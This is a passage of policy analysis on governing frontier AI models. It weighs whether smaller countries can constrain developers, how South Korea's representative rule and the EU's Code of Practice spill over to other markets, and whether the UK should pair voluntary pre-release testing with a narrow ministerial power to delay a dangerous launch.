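A legal duty would not necessarily work better in a country without a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues summarise the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that such countries can do little to constrain the companies that build frontier models, that their attempts are now counterproductive, and that they should instead govern how people use AI within their borders. A medium-sized country that demanded a month of testing before every launch might get new models a month later than everyone else, or not at all. South Korea partly counters this argument, because its rule on local representatives covers OpenAI and Google, but appointing a representative is a much smaller burden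 for them than delaying a launch.

Other countries may also benefit from the EU's rules without passing their own. Schwab and colleagues describe two views. On one, a developer can sell the same model everywhere but supply detailed safety documents only in Europe, so only Europe benefits. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's Code change the model itself, and building a less safe version for other markets would cost too much. Both can be true, because a safeguard built into a model also protects users outside the EU, while the Model Report explaining how well it works goes only to the AI Office.

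Voluntary testing works well for finding flaws that a developer is willing to fix. It fails when a developer knows about a serious danger and launches anyway, which may be rare but is when a government most needs some power. The UK could keep voluntary testing for nearly every model and give ministers a narrow power to delay a release when there is strong evidence of a severe danger that the developer has not fixed. That power would have to apply equally to models that the institute has never tested, because otherwise a developer with something to hide could avoid it by declining the test.
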